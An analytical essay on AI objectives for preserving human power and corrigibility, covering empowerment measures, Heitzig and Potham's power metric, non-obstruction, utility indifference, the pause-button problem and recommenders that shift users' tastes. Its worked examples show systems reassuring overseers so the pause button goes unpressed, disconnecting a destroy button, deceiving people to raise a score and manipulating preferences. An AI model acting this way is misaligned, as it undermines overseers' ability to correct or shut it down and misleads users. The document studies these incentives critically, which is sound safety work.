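*R*(*x*; *s*) = max E[*γ*ᴺ], over all policies.

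Here *N* is the number of steps the policy takes to reach *s*, E is the average over chance events, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. The system is penalised for every state that is harder to reach than if the system had done nothing.

Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and a public archive is two steps away, so its reachability is 0.81. If the system burns the archive down, reachability falls to 0 and the system is penalised. If it instead persuades everyone that the archive is full of forgeries, the best policy still reaches it in two steps, and reachability stays at 0.81. The maximum over policies doesn't reflect people's ignorance, just as the maximum over actions doesn't in empowerment.

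Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, penalises a system for actions that change its own ability to satisfy a set of auxiliary objectives. It penalises gains as well as losses, so it can discourage a system from accumulating power, including by persuasion. But it measures only the system's abilities, so if citizens forget that the archive exists and the system can still pursue its auxiliary objectives as well as before, the penalty is zero. Yang and colleagues criticise both measures on similar grounds, because a state can remain accessible after a bystander's own actions no longer lead to it.

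Designers could respond by including people's beliefs in the description of the state. Persuading everyone that the archive is worthless would then change the state, and relative reachability would penalise the system if the old beliefs became harder to restore. However, a system persuasive enough to change everyone's minds back would keep the old beliefs within reach, so the most skilful manipulators would receive the smallest penalties.

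### Knowing that a combination exists

All these measures treat a person as able to do something if some action would achieve it. Logicians who study ability, among them Wiebe van der Hoek, Michael Wooldridge, Wojciech Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes, have shown how much this leaves out. Consider someone in front of a locked safe, and three statements about her:

1. Some combination opens the safe.
2. She knows that some combination opens it.
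3. There is a combination that she knows will open it.

The first two statements are true of almost anyone who has seen a safe, but only the third means that she knows how to open it. The difference is the order of "every" and "some". The second statement is true because for *every* lock setting she considers possible, *some* combination works. For the third to be true, *some* single combination would have to work for *every* one of those settings. Likewise, the visitor facing unlabelled doors knows that a door leads to the library, but no single door leads there in every arrangement she considers possible.

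When a task takes several steps, a person knows how to do it only if she has a plan she can follow with the information available at each step. The plan can't require different actions in situations that look the same to her, but it can include finding things out. A safe whose lock takes three two-digit numbers has a million possible combinations. At ten seconds each, she could try them all in about 116 days, so she knows how to open the safe within a year, but not by tonight. If the lock jammed after three mistakes, she would no longer know how to open it within a year either. Someone could therefore deprive her of know-how by making the consequences of mistakes worse, without changing the combination or hiding anything from her.

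Groups may also need to pool what their members know. Two bank officers who each know half the combination to a safe can open it only if they find each other and share their halves. Voters are in the same position if the facts they need are scattered among them.

Whether people know how to achieve a goal also depends on how the goal is described. The administrator's citizens know how to vote for a replacement, but they may not know how to vote for better hospitals. To do that, they would need to know whether a rival would run the hospitals better, and the administrator writes the reports. Testing only whether citizens understand the ballot would miss this.

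A measure that also counted know-how would capture much of what empowerment omits, but it would still miss desire, because a person can know the combination to a safe and no longer want what is inside. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also object that empowerment ignores people's goals and limited rationality, and they base their own measure on a model of how people behave.

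## An objective that models how people behave: Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Empowerment does not account for the missing labels on the visitor's doors. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed scoring people by what they would achieve if they acted as people really do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026) revises that proposal and is the most developed attempt so far to fix this problem.

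The system needs a model of how the world changes and a *goal-conditioned policy* for each person, which models how that person would act given a particular goal. The policy can reflect habits, mistakes, social norms and wrong beliefs. A goal is a set of states that would satisfy the person, such as all the states in which they are in the library.

A person's *capability* for a goal *g* is 1 in any state that already meets it. In any other state *s* from which things can still change, it is

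*C*(*s*) = *γ* E[*C*(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state and E averages over what may happen if the person behaves as the model predicts for someone with that goal. As in relative reachability, *γ* makes distant successes count for less. Capability is therefore the probability that the person reaches the goal, reduced for delay.

The campaign to persuade everyone that the public archive is full of forgeries can reduce capability, although it doesn't change relative reachability. A historian who wants authentic records would now look elsewhere, so her capability for that goal falls. Her capability for the goal of standing in the archive stays the same, because someone with that goal would still walk there. Whether capability falls therefore depends on how the designers describe people's goals.

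Individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*ᶻ.

The exponent *z* must be greater than 1, so that reliable control counts for more than luck, and the 2026 paper suggests 2. With *z* = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1), or 1 bit, of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

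The main argument for an exponent of 2 is symmetry. A person who can bring about any one of *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of power. If the outcome is instead picked at random whatever she does, this exponent gives her −log₂ *k* bits. The symmetry makes the scale tidy, but it isn't evidence about how much people value reliability.

### The eight doors again

Suppose the visitor can again go through one of eight doors, and ignore discounting. The measure requires every state to meet at least one possible goal, so we add a ninth goal of being in the corridor, which she meets by staying put. The sum is then 1 for the corridor plus the squared capabilities for the eight rooms.

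| Situation | Capability for each room | Sum | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 3 bits |
| Four labels missing | 1 for four rooms, 1/4 for four | 5.25 | 2.39 bits | 3 bits |
| Four doors bricked up | 1 for four rooms, 0 for four | 5 | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |
| No labels | 1/8 | 1.125 | 0.17 bits | 3 bits |
| False labels | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| True labels, but someone has led her to want only room 3 | 1 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 3 bits |

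Ignorance lowers a person's power on this measure. Removing four labels lowers the visitor's power almost as much as bricking up four doors, and false labels reduce it more than missing ones. A system that maximised this score would have a reason to label the doors correctly. In the society with the annual vote, it would have a reason to explain the ballot and give people what they need to judge a rival, if better hospitals were among the goals it counted.

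But the last row is the same as the first. The capability for room 5 is the probability that the visitor would reach room 5 *if she wanted to*. Leading her to want room 3 doesn't change what she would do if she wanted room 5, so it doesn't change her power. The score depends on much of what people know and believe, but it doesn't change when they stop wanting an option.

The numbers also depend on the list of goals. Without the ninth goal, the visitor facing unlabelled doors would have −3 bits instead of 0.17. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that a list can distort the score, for instance because some goals come in many more variations than others. One alternative it offers is to make every possible state a goal. The designers would then have no discretion over which goals to include, but every arrangement of switches that nobody cares about would count as a goal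 too.

### Why count goals that nobody has?

Heitzig and Potham left out people's actual goals because goals change, predictions of them are uncertain, and the same behaviour can fit many goals. They also wanted the system to stay open to correction, so they assumed that people's goals might change at any time and gave every possible goal equal weight.

Because the score doesn't depend on what people currently want, a system also can't raise it by making them want something easier. If the designers instead weighted each room by how likely the visitor is to want it, the system would have an influence incentive. With four labels missing and every room equally likely, the average squared capability would be 0.53, and the system could raise it to 1 without adding any labels by persuading visitors to want only the labelled rooms.

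The 2026 paper suggests exploring such weights as a middle way between ignoring people's goals and learning them. The paper's own measure gives the system no direct reward for changing what people want, but also no reason to avoid it. That is enough only if nothing else in the objective rewards changing what they want. The paper also considers using the measure as a limit, so that the system does what its current user wants as long as total human power does not fall. An administrator that found contented citizens easier to serve could then make them contented without violating the limit.

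### Power over a shared decision

Many important options depend on what other people want. When the system calculates one person's capability, it averages over the goals that everyone else might have. For example, suppose a committee of five decides by majority whether to replace its chair, and a member wants a replacement. She gets it if at least two of the other four agree with her. If each of them is equally likely to want either result, the probability of that is 11/16, or about 69%.

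Suppose the chair has persuaded the other four to want no change. The member's real chance is zero, but the measure still gives 69%, because it averages over what her colleagues might have wanted. Preference shaping can therefore take an option away from a dissenter without changing her measured power. The same problem arises on a larger scale in an electorate.

To combine people's scores, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses

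*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*),

where the sum runs over people and a larger *ξ* gives more protection to those with least power. Suppose *ξ* is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. Taking away one person's only choice lowers *P*, however much the other gains. This answers part of the worry that an assistant might empower its user at a bystander's expense. The protection has limits, though. With three people who start at 1 bit each, *P* rises if one falls to 0 and the other two end up with more than 2 bits each.

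Another formula adds up *P* over time and over chance events, with penalties for unequal or uncertain results. The system then favours actions that score well but, as a precaution, doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. The measure will almost certainly omit some aspects of power, and a system that maximised it might sacrifice them.

### Menus, confirmations and promises

The 2026 paper derives several kinds of behaviour from the objective, including how many options to offer. An empowerment maximiser would offer as many as possible, but people make more mistakes when they have more options. The paper assumes that a person picks the option she wants with probability *e*^*β* / (*e*^*β* + *k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options and *β* measures how reliably she chooses. Power is then highest when *k* is about (*e*^*β* − 1)/(*z* − 1).

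With *β* = 3 and an exponent of 2, the best menu has 19 options and gives 2.40 bits, compared with 1.60 bits for 4 options and 1.51 bits for 100. But the person gets what she wants from the 19-option menu only 53% of the time, compared with 87% for the 4-option menu. In this model, the best menu for an exponent of 2 always has a success rate a little above one half. The system limits the menu, but many people would find 19 options overwhelming if they chose wrongly almost half the time. A higher exponent would give shorter menus and fewer mistakes.

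The system would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B and names the wrong one 10% of the time. If she is asked to confirm and her answers disagree, the process starts again. With *γ* = 0.99, her capability is 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. It eventually obeys because otherwise she could never reach her goal. Confirmation catches mistakes, but a person whose wishes the system has changed will sincerely confirm the new ones.

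The third behaviour is making binding promises. In an example by Heitzig and Potham, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot commits to doing A after one button and B after the other, a person who always chooses well has 1 bit of power. If it does A whichever button she presses, she has 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't tell her which does what, she can only guess and has −1 bit. To give her the most power, the robot therefore labels the buttons and commits to doing what the labels say.

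More generally, under strong assumptions about the person's rationality, the robot never loses by openly committing to what it would have done anyway. In practice, it could not fully explain a complicated plan. If it could offer only a few buttons, it would look for the few plans that together best serve the possible goals. The robot would then be choosing which options the person sees, and a person with an unusual goal might find no button for it.

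Heitzig and Potham also trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without the robot guessing what someone wants, though only for one simulated person in a very simple world.

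In one of the paper's calculations, a person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals while awake and could ask for a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any given step is below about one in a million. Few people would object in this case, but a system with this objective could also have reason to stop people from giving up options deliberately, like the couple in Elster's example who marry so that neither will leave on a whim.

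In another example, a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches, and a person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands those over and opens the next box. The person's power grows, but the robot's grows faster because only the robot understands the remaining switches. The same could happen with a robot that did scientific research, since people might not understand some of its findings. They would then increasingly depend on the robot to tell them what it could do, which is close to epistemic capture.

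*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests making the system plan as if it might break down or start reducing human power at any step. The system would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it, and probably to preserve sources of information that it doesn't control. Like the other incentives, this one depends on what people could do if they wanted to.

### When false beliefs raise the score

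The objective rewards what people achieve, so it rewards true beliefs only when they help. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which true beliefs don't help. Two people each choose whether to cooperate, and each has a single goal. The numbers are each person's chance of reaching their goal.

| | Second person cooperates | Second person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First person cooperates | 3/4 for each | 1/3 for the first, 1 for the second |
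| First person refuses | 1 for the first, 1/3 for the second | 1/6 for each |

Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other to refuse (a chance of 1/3 rather than 1/6), and by refusing if they expect the other to cooperate. So if both predict each other correctly, one cooperates and the other refuses, and their chances are 1/3 and 1 respectively. If the system convinces each that the other will refuse, both cooperate and each has a chance of 3/4. With *z* = 2 and *ξ* = 1, this raises total power from −3.32 bits to −1.83 bits, so the system prefers to deceive them.

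Both papers warn that a system might do this, but leave open whether that would be undesirable, since the system would do it only when it increases total human power. This is too generous, because the person who would otherwise have refused loses a quarter of her chance of success and can't object to a deception she doesn't know about. People who discovered the practice would also have reason to distrust everything else the system told them about each other, including how many of them wanted to replace it.

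The proposed remedy is a penalty based on the divergence between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the system's model predicts. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The penalty would discourage the system from lying about other people and encourage it to share its predictions. It would have to be large enough to outweigh what the system gains by deceiving people, and it would not cover false beliefs about anything other than people's behaviour, such as the state of the hospitals.

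A penalty on falsehood also would not prevent a system from changing what people want and then reporting the result accurately. For example, an administrator that had made most citizens content could truthfully tell the rest that few people shared their discontent.

All of this depends on the model of human behaviour. If the model wrongly assumes that visitors can read the labels, the measure will give them 3.17 bits even though they can't. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, particularly of people, and calls for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

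### Non-obstruction and the blue shoes

Alex Turner, who helped propose attainable utility preservation, had described a related standard in 2020 to explain the appeal of *corrigibility*. He defined a corrigible AI system as one that lets people correct it without manipulating them. He ruled out manipulation because being able to correct a system does people little good if it can manipulate them into making the corrections it wants.

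His standard, *non-obstruction*, compares people's prospects with and without the system. Let *V*(*P*) be how well things turn out, judged by goal *P*, when people act as they would if they had that goal. A system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every *P* in the set,

*V*(*P*) with the system on ≥ *V*(*P*) with it off.

Like Heitzig and Potham's measure, Turner's proposal covers many possible goals and accounts for how people would really behave. But it doesn't add up results across goals, so a gain for one goal can't compensate for a loss to another. Turner offered it as a way of thinking about what people want from AI, and acknowledged that *V* would be extremely hard to calculate.

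A published reply argued that the standard could require a system to withhold useful information. Suppose people will eventually want either P or Q but can't yet tell them apart. Their present plan is excellent for Q and poor for P. The system could tell them about another plan that would be 99% as good for Q and far better for P. They would then switch, and the result would be slightly worse for Q, so a strictly non-obstructive system has to withhold that plan. It might even have to help lock people into a narrow plan before they could reconsider.

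The critic first suggested comparing the system with what people would do if they knew everything it knew, but came to doubt this because the system could then act in ways that are safe only for people with that knowledge. Turner proposed a small tolerance instead, and the critic agreed that this would handle the likely cases. For example, a rule that people must always keep at least 98% of what they could have achieved without the system would permit the helpful advice about P and Q. However, if each new system is compared with the world just before it arrived, small losses can accumulate. Thirty-five systems that each reduced what people could achieve by 2% would together reduce it by about half.

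Turner also offered a test for manipulation. If someone asks an AI system for help choosing shoes and would end up buying the blue pair whatever her initial preferences, Turner would say she is probably being manipulated. A system that doesn't manipulate people lets their actions depend on their preferences. The test detects an assistant that leads every visitor to room 3 regardless of what she came for, but not one that puts false labels on the doors, because visitors with different wishes would still go to different rooms. Non-obstruction would count the harm done by the false labels.

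The test detects influence on a preference only if it uses the preference the person had before the influence. Suppose eight visitors arrive wanting eight different rooms, and an assistant talks all of them into wanting room 3. The assistant fails if the test uses the preferences they arrived with, because all eight end up in the same room, but it passes if the test uses their preferences when they reach the doors, because each visitor then gets the room she wants.

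Non-obstruction has the same ambiguity. If we assume that people keep goal *P*, the comparison leaves out persuasion. To include it, we have to consider people who start with *P*, allow the system to talk them out of it, and still judge the result by *P*.

Heitzig and Potham's measure could be changed in a similar way. As written, it assumes that a person keeps a goal until she succeeds or fails. If the model let the assistant talk her out of it on the way, she would have a capability of 1 for room 3 and the corridor, and 0 for the other seven rooms. Her power would fall from 3.17 bits to 1 bit. But the revised measure would reflect only influence that the assistant has yet to exert. Once she wants room 3, a new calculation from her present state would again give 3.17 bits.

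Scoring people by their original preferences also counts honest persuasion as harm. If the blue shoes are the only pair that won't fall apart in the rain, a truthful assistant might lead almost everyone to buy them. The identical purchases are grounds for suspicion, but telling advice from manipulation requires examining how the assistant changed people's minds. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Designers who adopt that condition still have to decide which influence is inappropriate.

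## A pause button that always works: why a system may gain from making it unwanted

Suppose a system has a task to carry out, and people can stop it with a pause button. A rule forbids the system to disable the button. The system scores 100 if it runs and 20 if people pause it. People will press the button with probability 0.3, so its expected score is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

The system could also reassure people, at a cost of 5 points, which would cut the probability of a press to 0.05. Its expected score would then be

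0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 − 5 = 91.

A system that maximises its score will therefore reassure people, whether or not they have good reason to worry. It follows the rule in both cases, because the button still works.

Reassurance raises the system's expected score when the fall in the probability of a press, multiplied by the difference between the two scores, is greater than the number of points the system gives up to provide it. Here that product is 0.25 × 80 = 20, so the system would give up as many as 20 points.

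### What the result depends on

The incentive disappears if people's decisions are too hard to influence, or if the system loses little when paused. With these numbers, a score of 80 or more for being paused would remove the incentive.

The calculation also assumes that the system cares only about consequences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the same assumption. Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. One condition is that the agent cares about whether it has interfered with the button only because of the consequences.

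Thorstad objects that a shutdown request changes the situation, because it is evidence that something may be badly wrong and because an agent that respects people's preferences may also want to comply for its own sake. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. This is a good reply to the claim that systems will defy requests. It helps less when a system prevents the request, just as the dog's obedience doesn't help if its owner never sees it pick something up and so never tells it to drop it.

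A system could still value people's judgement before they make a request. The calculation assumed that running is worth 100 whatever reason people have for pressing. Suppose instead that people press only when the plan is flawed, and that running a flawed plan scores −100. If the system leaves people alone, it still expects 76. If it reassures them, a flawed plan goes ahead 25% of the time, and it expects

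0.7 × 100 + 0.25 × (−100) + 0.05 × 20 − 5 = 41.

Reassurance now lowers the system's score by 35 points. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that a system has a reason to let people switch it off if it knows its estimate of what they want may be wrong.

That reason weakens if the system is overconfident or regards people as poor judges, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out. A system that has another way to learn what people want may also prefer to disable the switch, learn what they want, and then decide.

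Carey and Everitt describe a further problem, in which a person wants one of three things and, if the system manipulates her, always asks for the next one on the list. The system gains slightly from manipulating her, so it does, then corrects for the shift and gives her what she originally wanted. But if it is wrong about how manipulation affects her, it gives her the wrong thing every time. Although it is trying to satisfy her, she can't correct it by telling it what she wants.

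### Making the system indifferent

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigibility" to the technical literature. Under its definition, a corrigible system must tolerate correction, repair or report broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it builds new systems. It also must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, even though most goals would give it a reason to.

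They proved a general version of the pause-button calculation. If the score for being paused is low enough, the system will give up points to make a press less likely. If it is high enough, the system will give up points to make a press more likely, perhaps by doing something alarming. Suppose that frightening people also lowers the system's score by 5 points and raises the probability of a press by 0.25. If being paused scores between 80 and 120, the system has no reason to influence people either way. If influence takes only 1 point, that range shrinks to between 96 and 104, so the designers have to set the score more precisely as the system becomes more persuasive.

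Soares and colleagues rejected the alternative of penalising manipulation, because the system would still gain from changing its programmers' beliefs and would look for ways to do so that the definition of manipulation didn't cover. They compared the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster to counteract a heating coil that burns the bread. Their objection applies strongly to reassurance, because reassurance can consist entirely of true statements.

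They examined a different approach, which Armstrong (2010) introduced in *Utility indifference*. In his scenario, someone is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal, so the AI has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed removing that reason by making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

Under indifference, the system receives a bonus when people press the button, which raises its expected score to what it would have been without a press. In the example the bonus is 80, so the expected score is 100 whether or not people pause the system. Reassuring people would lower the expected score to 95 in both cases, so the system has no incentive to do it. Soares and colleagues proved that such a system won't give up any expected score, however little, merely to change the probability of a press.

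But the same result means that the system won't give up any points to keep people informed. If warning them of a fault would lower its score by 1 point, the system expects 99 points with the warning and 100 without it, so it doesn't warn them. It also won't give up any points to make sure that machinery it builds obeys the button too.

Indifference also doesn't prevent manipulation that helps with the task. If reassured people interfere less and this raises the net score for running to 101, the system reassures them. Carey and Everitt constructed a case of this kind, in which the system obeys every request to shut down, but its manipulation sometimes keeps a person from making one. On average, she ends up worse off than if the system had been off.

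A subtler problem is that a system indifferent to whether people press the button can still gain by influencing when they press it. Its score is the average over the cases in which they don't press, so it gains if they press in the cases where it would score badly. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and its expected score is 10.

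The reverse matters more for keeping people informed. Suppose a hospital reform is equally likely to score 10 or 0 on the system's measure, but the measure is flawed and patients suffer when the score is 10. People notice the harm in half of those cases and press the button. Only a third of the unpressed cases then score 10, so the system's expected value is 3.33. Persuading people that nothing is wrong raises it to 5. Soares and colleagues warn that an indifferent system could try to change its programmers for this reason.

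Later versions fix some of these faults. *Causal indifference* has the system plan for both possible instructions as if its own conduct couldn't affect which one it receives. This gives it a reason to make sure its machinery can shut down, but Carey and Everitt note that it still has no reason to inform people properly. Thorstad discusses another method, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simulated agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. He objects that such an agent can pass up any amount of reward that a longer run would bring.

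### Would people know when to press?

Carey and Everitt's main result is that a system leaves people in control, whatever they turn out to want, only if it obeys them and they ask it to stop whenever they should. Obedience alone is not enough, because people who haven't noticed a problem won't ask the system to stop.

They call the second condition *vigilance*. A person is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given the information she has, she should expect to be worse off if the system continues. In symbols,

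if E[*U* | *information*] < E[*U* with shutdown | *information*], she requests shutdown,

where *U* is how well things go for her. She may also request it more often than necessary. A system is *obedient* if it would shut down completely whenever she asked, including any other systems it had created.

Turner's standard of non-obstruction requires that people do at least as well with the system as without it, across many possible goals. Carey and Everitt compare running the system with shutting it down, and consider changes in people's values and the resulting changes in behaviour. They prove that being obedient and ensuring vigilance are together necessary and sufficient for a system to be non-obstructive under every such change that doesn't make people less vigilant. Any weaker requirement fails for some possible goal, since a person may care enormously about the one occasion when she missed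 a fault or the system ignored her.

A system can meet both conditions and still make itself indispensable. If the hospitals would collapse without the administrator, a vigilant electorate would keep it even if it governed badly. Carey and Everitt therefore add *caution*, which requires that shutting the system down not leave people below a neutral level of well-being.

They say that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. The definition seems weaker than that, because whether people count as vigilant depends on the information they have. Suppose running a system is worth 100 to people when it is sound, which is 70% of the time, and −100 when it is faulty. Shutting it down is worth 0. If the system always reports that all is well, people learn nothing from the report and should expect 40 from letting it continue, so someone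 who never presses the button is vigilant. With honest reports, she would press it whenever there was a fault, and would expect 70. The system therefore meets the definition even though it withheld information that would have led her to stop it.

Vigilance requires people not to be fooled by glowing reports, so the administrator couldn't meet this requirement by convincing citizens that a worthless report was reliable. But a mandate that relied on vigilance would also have to specify how much people can find out.

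Carey and Everitt acknowledge that other manipulation remains possible. A system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because she is better off overall. They also concede that their definitions of vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for people, which designers don't know. If designers knew this, they would have much less need for a system that takes instructions.

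### When a system leaves the button connected

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* instead starts from an objective that rewards people's power to achieve many possible goals. In Proposition 10, a robot helps one person and can connect or disconnect two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each connected button gives her another choice, worth 1 bit of power. But she loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses it for good if she destroys it.

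The robot usually leaves the pause button connected, unless she is too likely to press either button or would lose too much help. It usually disconnects the destroy button. If she had a 1% chance of pressing that button at each step, she would lose the robot's help after about 100 steps on average. A vote to dismiss the administrator permanently is more like the destroy button than the pause button, unless a successor could soon provide the same help.

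The proposition takes the probability of pausing as given. To see what would happen if the robot could influence that probability, suppose the robot's help is worth 3 bits and it gives future steps almost full weight. With the paper's two inequality parameters set to 1, each bit of power the person lacks doubles the robot's loss. The table sets the loss to 1 when the pause button is disconnected, and leaves out the destroy button.

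| Pause button | Share of the time she pauses the robot | Robot's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0% | 0.50 |
| Connected | 5% | 0.675 |
| Disconnected | None | 1.00 |
| Connected | 30% | 1.55 |

The robot leaves the button connected if she would pause it less than one-seventh of the time. The paper's appendix uses a different function for the loss, so its thresholds differ, but there too the robot leaves the button connected if she would pause it rarely enough.

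We can infer from the proposition that a robot able to talk her down from 30% to 5% would have a reason to do so, and would then leave the button connected. It would do best with a button that works and that she never wants to press. The objective discourages hiding the button or telling her it is broken, because her ignorance would lower her measured power.

The inference holds only if the robot models its own conduct as affecting how often people press the button. The paper's framework allows people's behaviour to depend on the robot's past actions. But a robot that treated every goal as equally likely at every moment, whatever it had said to people, would not expect persuasion to work.

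### When informing people pays

Reassurance can also be honest. If a system performs well and publishes the evidence, people will be less inclined to pause it, and they are better off for having that evidence. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about a system that convinces its programmers it is safe by taking extra care to keep its new components correctable.

The difference appears when the system is faulty. Suppose that, in the first example, 30% of systems have a fault that their own score doesn't reflect. An outside audit deducts 5 points and reveals any fault. People then press the button if the audit finds a fault and leave it alone otherwise.

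| | Score if sound | Score if faulty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Outside audit | 95 | 15 | 71 |
| Reassurance | 91 | 91 | 91 |

A system prefers an audit if it knows it is sound, but prefers to reassure people if it is faulty or doesn't know. A useful test is therefore whether the system's message would have made people less likely to press the pause button even if the system had been failing. Someone other than the system has to apply this test, because it depends on knowing what a failure would look like.

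Under other objectives, an AI does better by informing people from the start. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an AI that share the same payoff but have different information. In one example, the person knows which version of an operating system she has, and the AI knows which version a piece of code suits. Running code that suits her version earns 3 or 5 points, and running code that doesn't loses 1 or 5. If the AI always asks permission without telling her about the code, they average 1 point. If it runs code for the older version without asking and asks only about code for the newer one, they average 1.75. If it tells her which code it has and lets her decide, they average 2.

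Garber and colleagues show that more information or communication never lowers the best payoff a person and an AI can achieve together, and that the AI can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows. But giving the person a little more information, short of everything the AI knows, can make it optimal for the AI to defer less. These results assume that the AI gains only when the person does, and training an AI on people's approval may not meet that condition.

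Heitzig and Potham's objective gave a system reason to label the visitor's doors. It would also give the system reason to tell people how the pause button works and when they might need it. Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to teach people useful skills too, but this is an intuition they haven't proved.

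## Recommenders and chatbots trained on users' approval

The pause-button calculation assumed a system that could already predict how people would react to reassurance. A system in training has to learn this from the results of its own actions. Researchers have studied whether such learning happens in recommenders, which choose the posts, videos or articles a person sees next, and in chatbots that companies train on users' reactions.

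None of these systems had a mandate to preserve users' options. The results are still relevant to systems that do, because rewarding a system for keeping options open does not remove any incentive to influence users that comes from the rest of its objective.

### A recommender that moves its users' tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes are points on a circle. Each item of content is also a point on the circle. Its value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two points, so a perfect match is worth 1, an item at a right angle 0, and an item on the opposite side −1. At each step the recommender offers a selection and the user picks an item from it, usually one close to their taste.

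Some tastes are easier to serve than others. Users near 270° on the circle consistently pick good matches, while users near 80° choose more erratically. If a feed offered every kind of item equally, a user at 270° would give an average score of about 0.86 per choice, and a user at 80° about 0.45. All the simulated users start near 130°. With a random feed, most of them drift towards 80°, so a recommender can get higher scores by moving them the other way.

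It can do so because users adapt to their feeds. They expect future selections to resemble what they have just seen, and they tend to adopt tastes that such a feed would satisfy, though they judge this prospect mostly by their current tastes. They are a little like Elster's fox, since they adjust to what they expect to be offered. In this model, making the whole catalogue searchable would stop the drift in tastes only if it changed what users expected to see.

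Carroll and colleagues trained their recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. A short-sighted version counted only the user's next choice. A long-term version also counted later choices, at almost full value. The researchers then retrained both versions with a penalty for shifting users' tastes. They did this by giving equal weight to three scores, which measured how well the chosen items suited users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

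| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender scored highest of the four when judged by users' tastes at the time, which it had helped to form. It scored 7.49, 42% higher than the penalised one's 5.28. Judged by users' initial tastes, it scored −0.08, about what items picked at random would have scored. A company would ordinarily see only the 7.49, because clicks and ratings reflect users' current tastes. It would conclude that the system had learned what people liked, when the system had largely changed their tastes to ones that were easier to satisfy.

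The short-sighted recommender also changed users, though less. It had no incentive to do so, but showing people more of what they already choose can still narrow what they come to expect.

The penalty worked, but it biased the system somewhat towards users' initial tastes. The penalised long-term system scored 6.21 when judged by those tastes and 5.28 when judged by users' current ones. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" standard because people also change without anyone steering them. Which preferences should be the standard is disputed.

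A real company could not fill in this table directly, because it sees people's choices but not their tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. It estimates a user's taste from past selections and choices, then predicts the next choice using an assumed rule about how tastes lead to choices. To forecast the effect of an undeployed recommender, the model simulates a choice, adds it to the history, estimates the new taste and repeats.

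Recommenders trained on these simulated forecasts ranked in the same order. The unpenalised one scored −1.24 by users' initial tastes, and the penalised one scored 5.61. But the forecasts overestimated the original unpenalised system's score by initial tastes, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. An audit that relied on them would have ranked the systems correctly but underestimated the damage.

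Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which a recommender can earn more reward by changing users' preferences, and can learn to do so. Their result shows that ordinary training can teach a recommender to do this, and that the usual score doesn't reveal it. They don't estimate how often recommenders on real platforms have the same opportunity.

### Investing in a user

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. It can do the latter by changing users' interests or by driving away the people who are hard to predict. They called such changes *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that an algorithm alters the data it will later receive.

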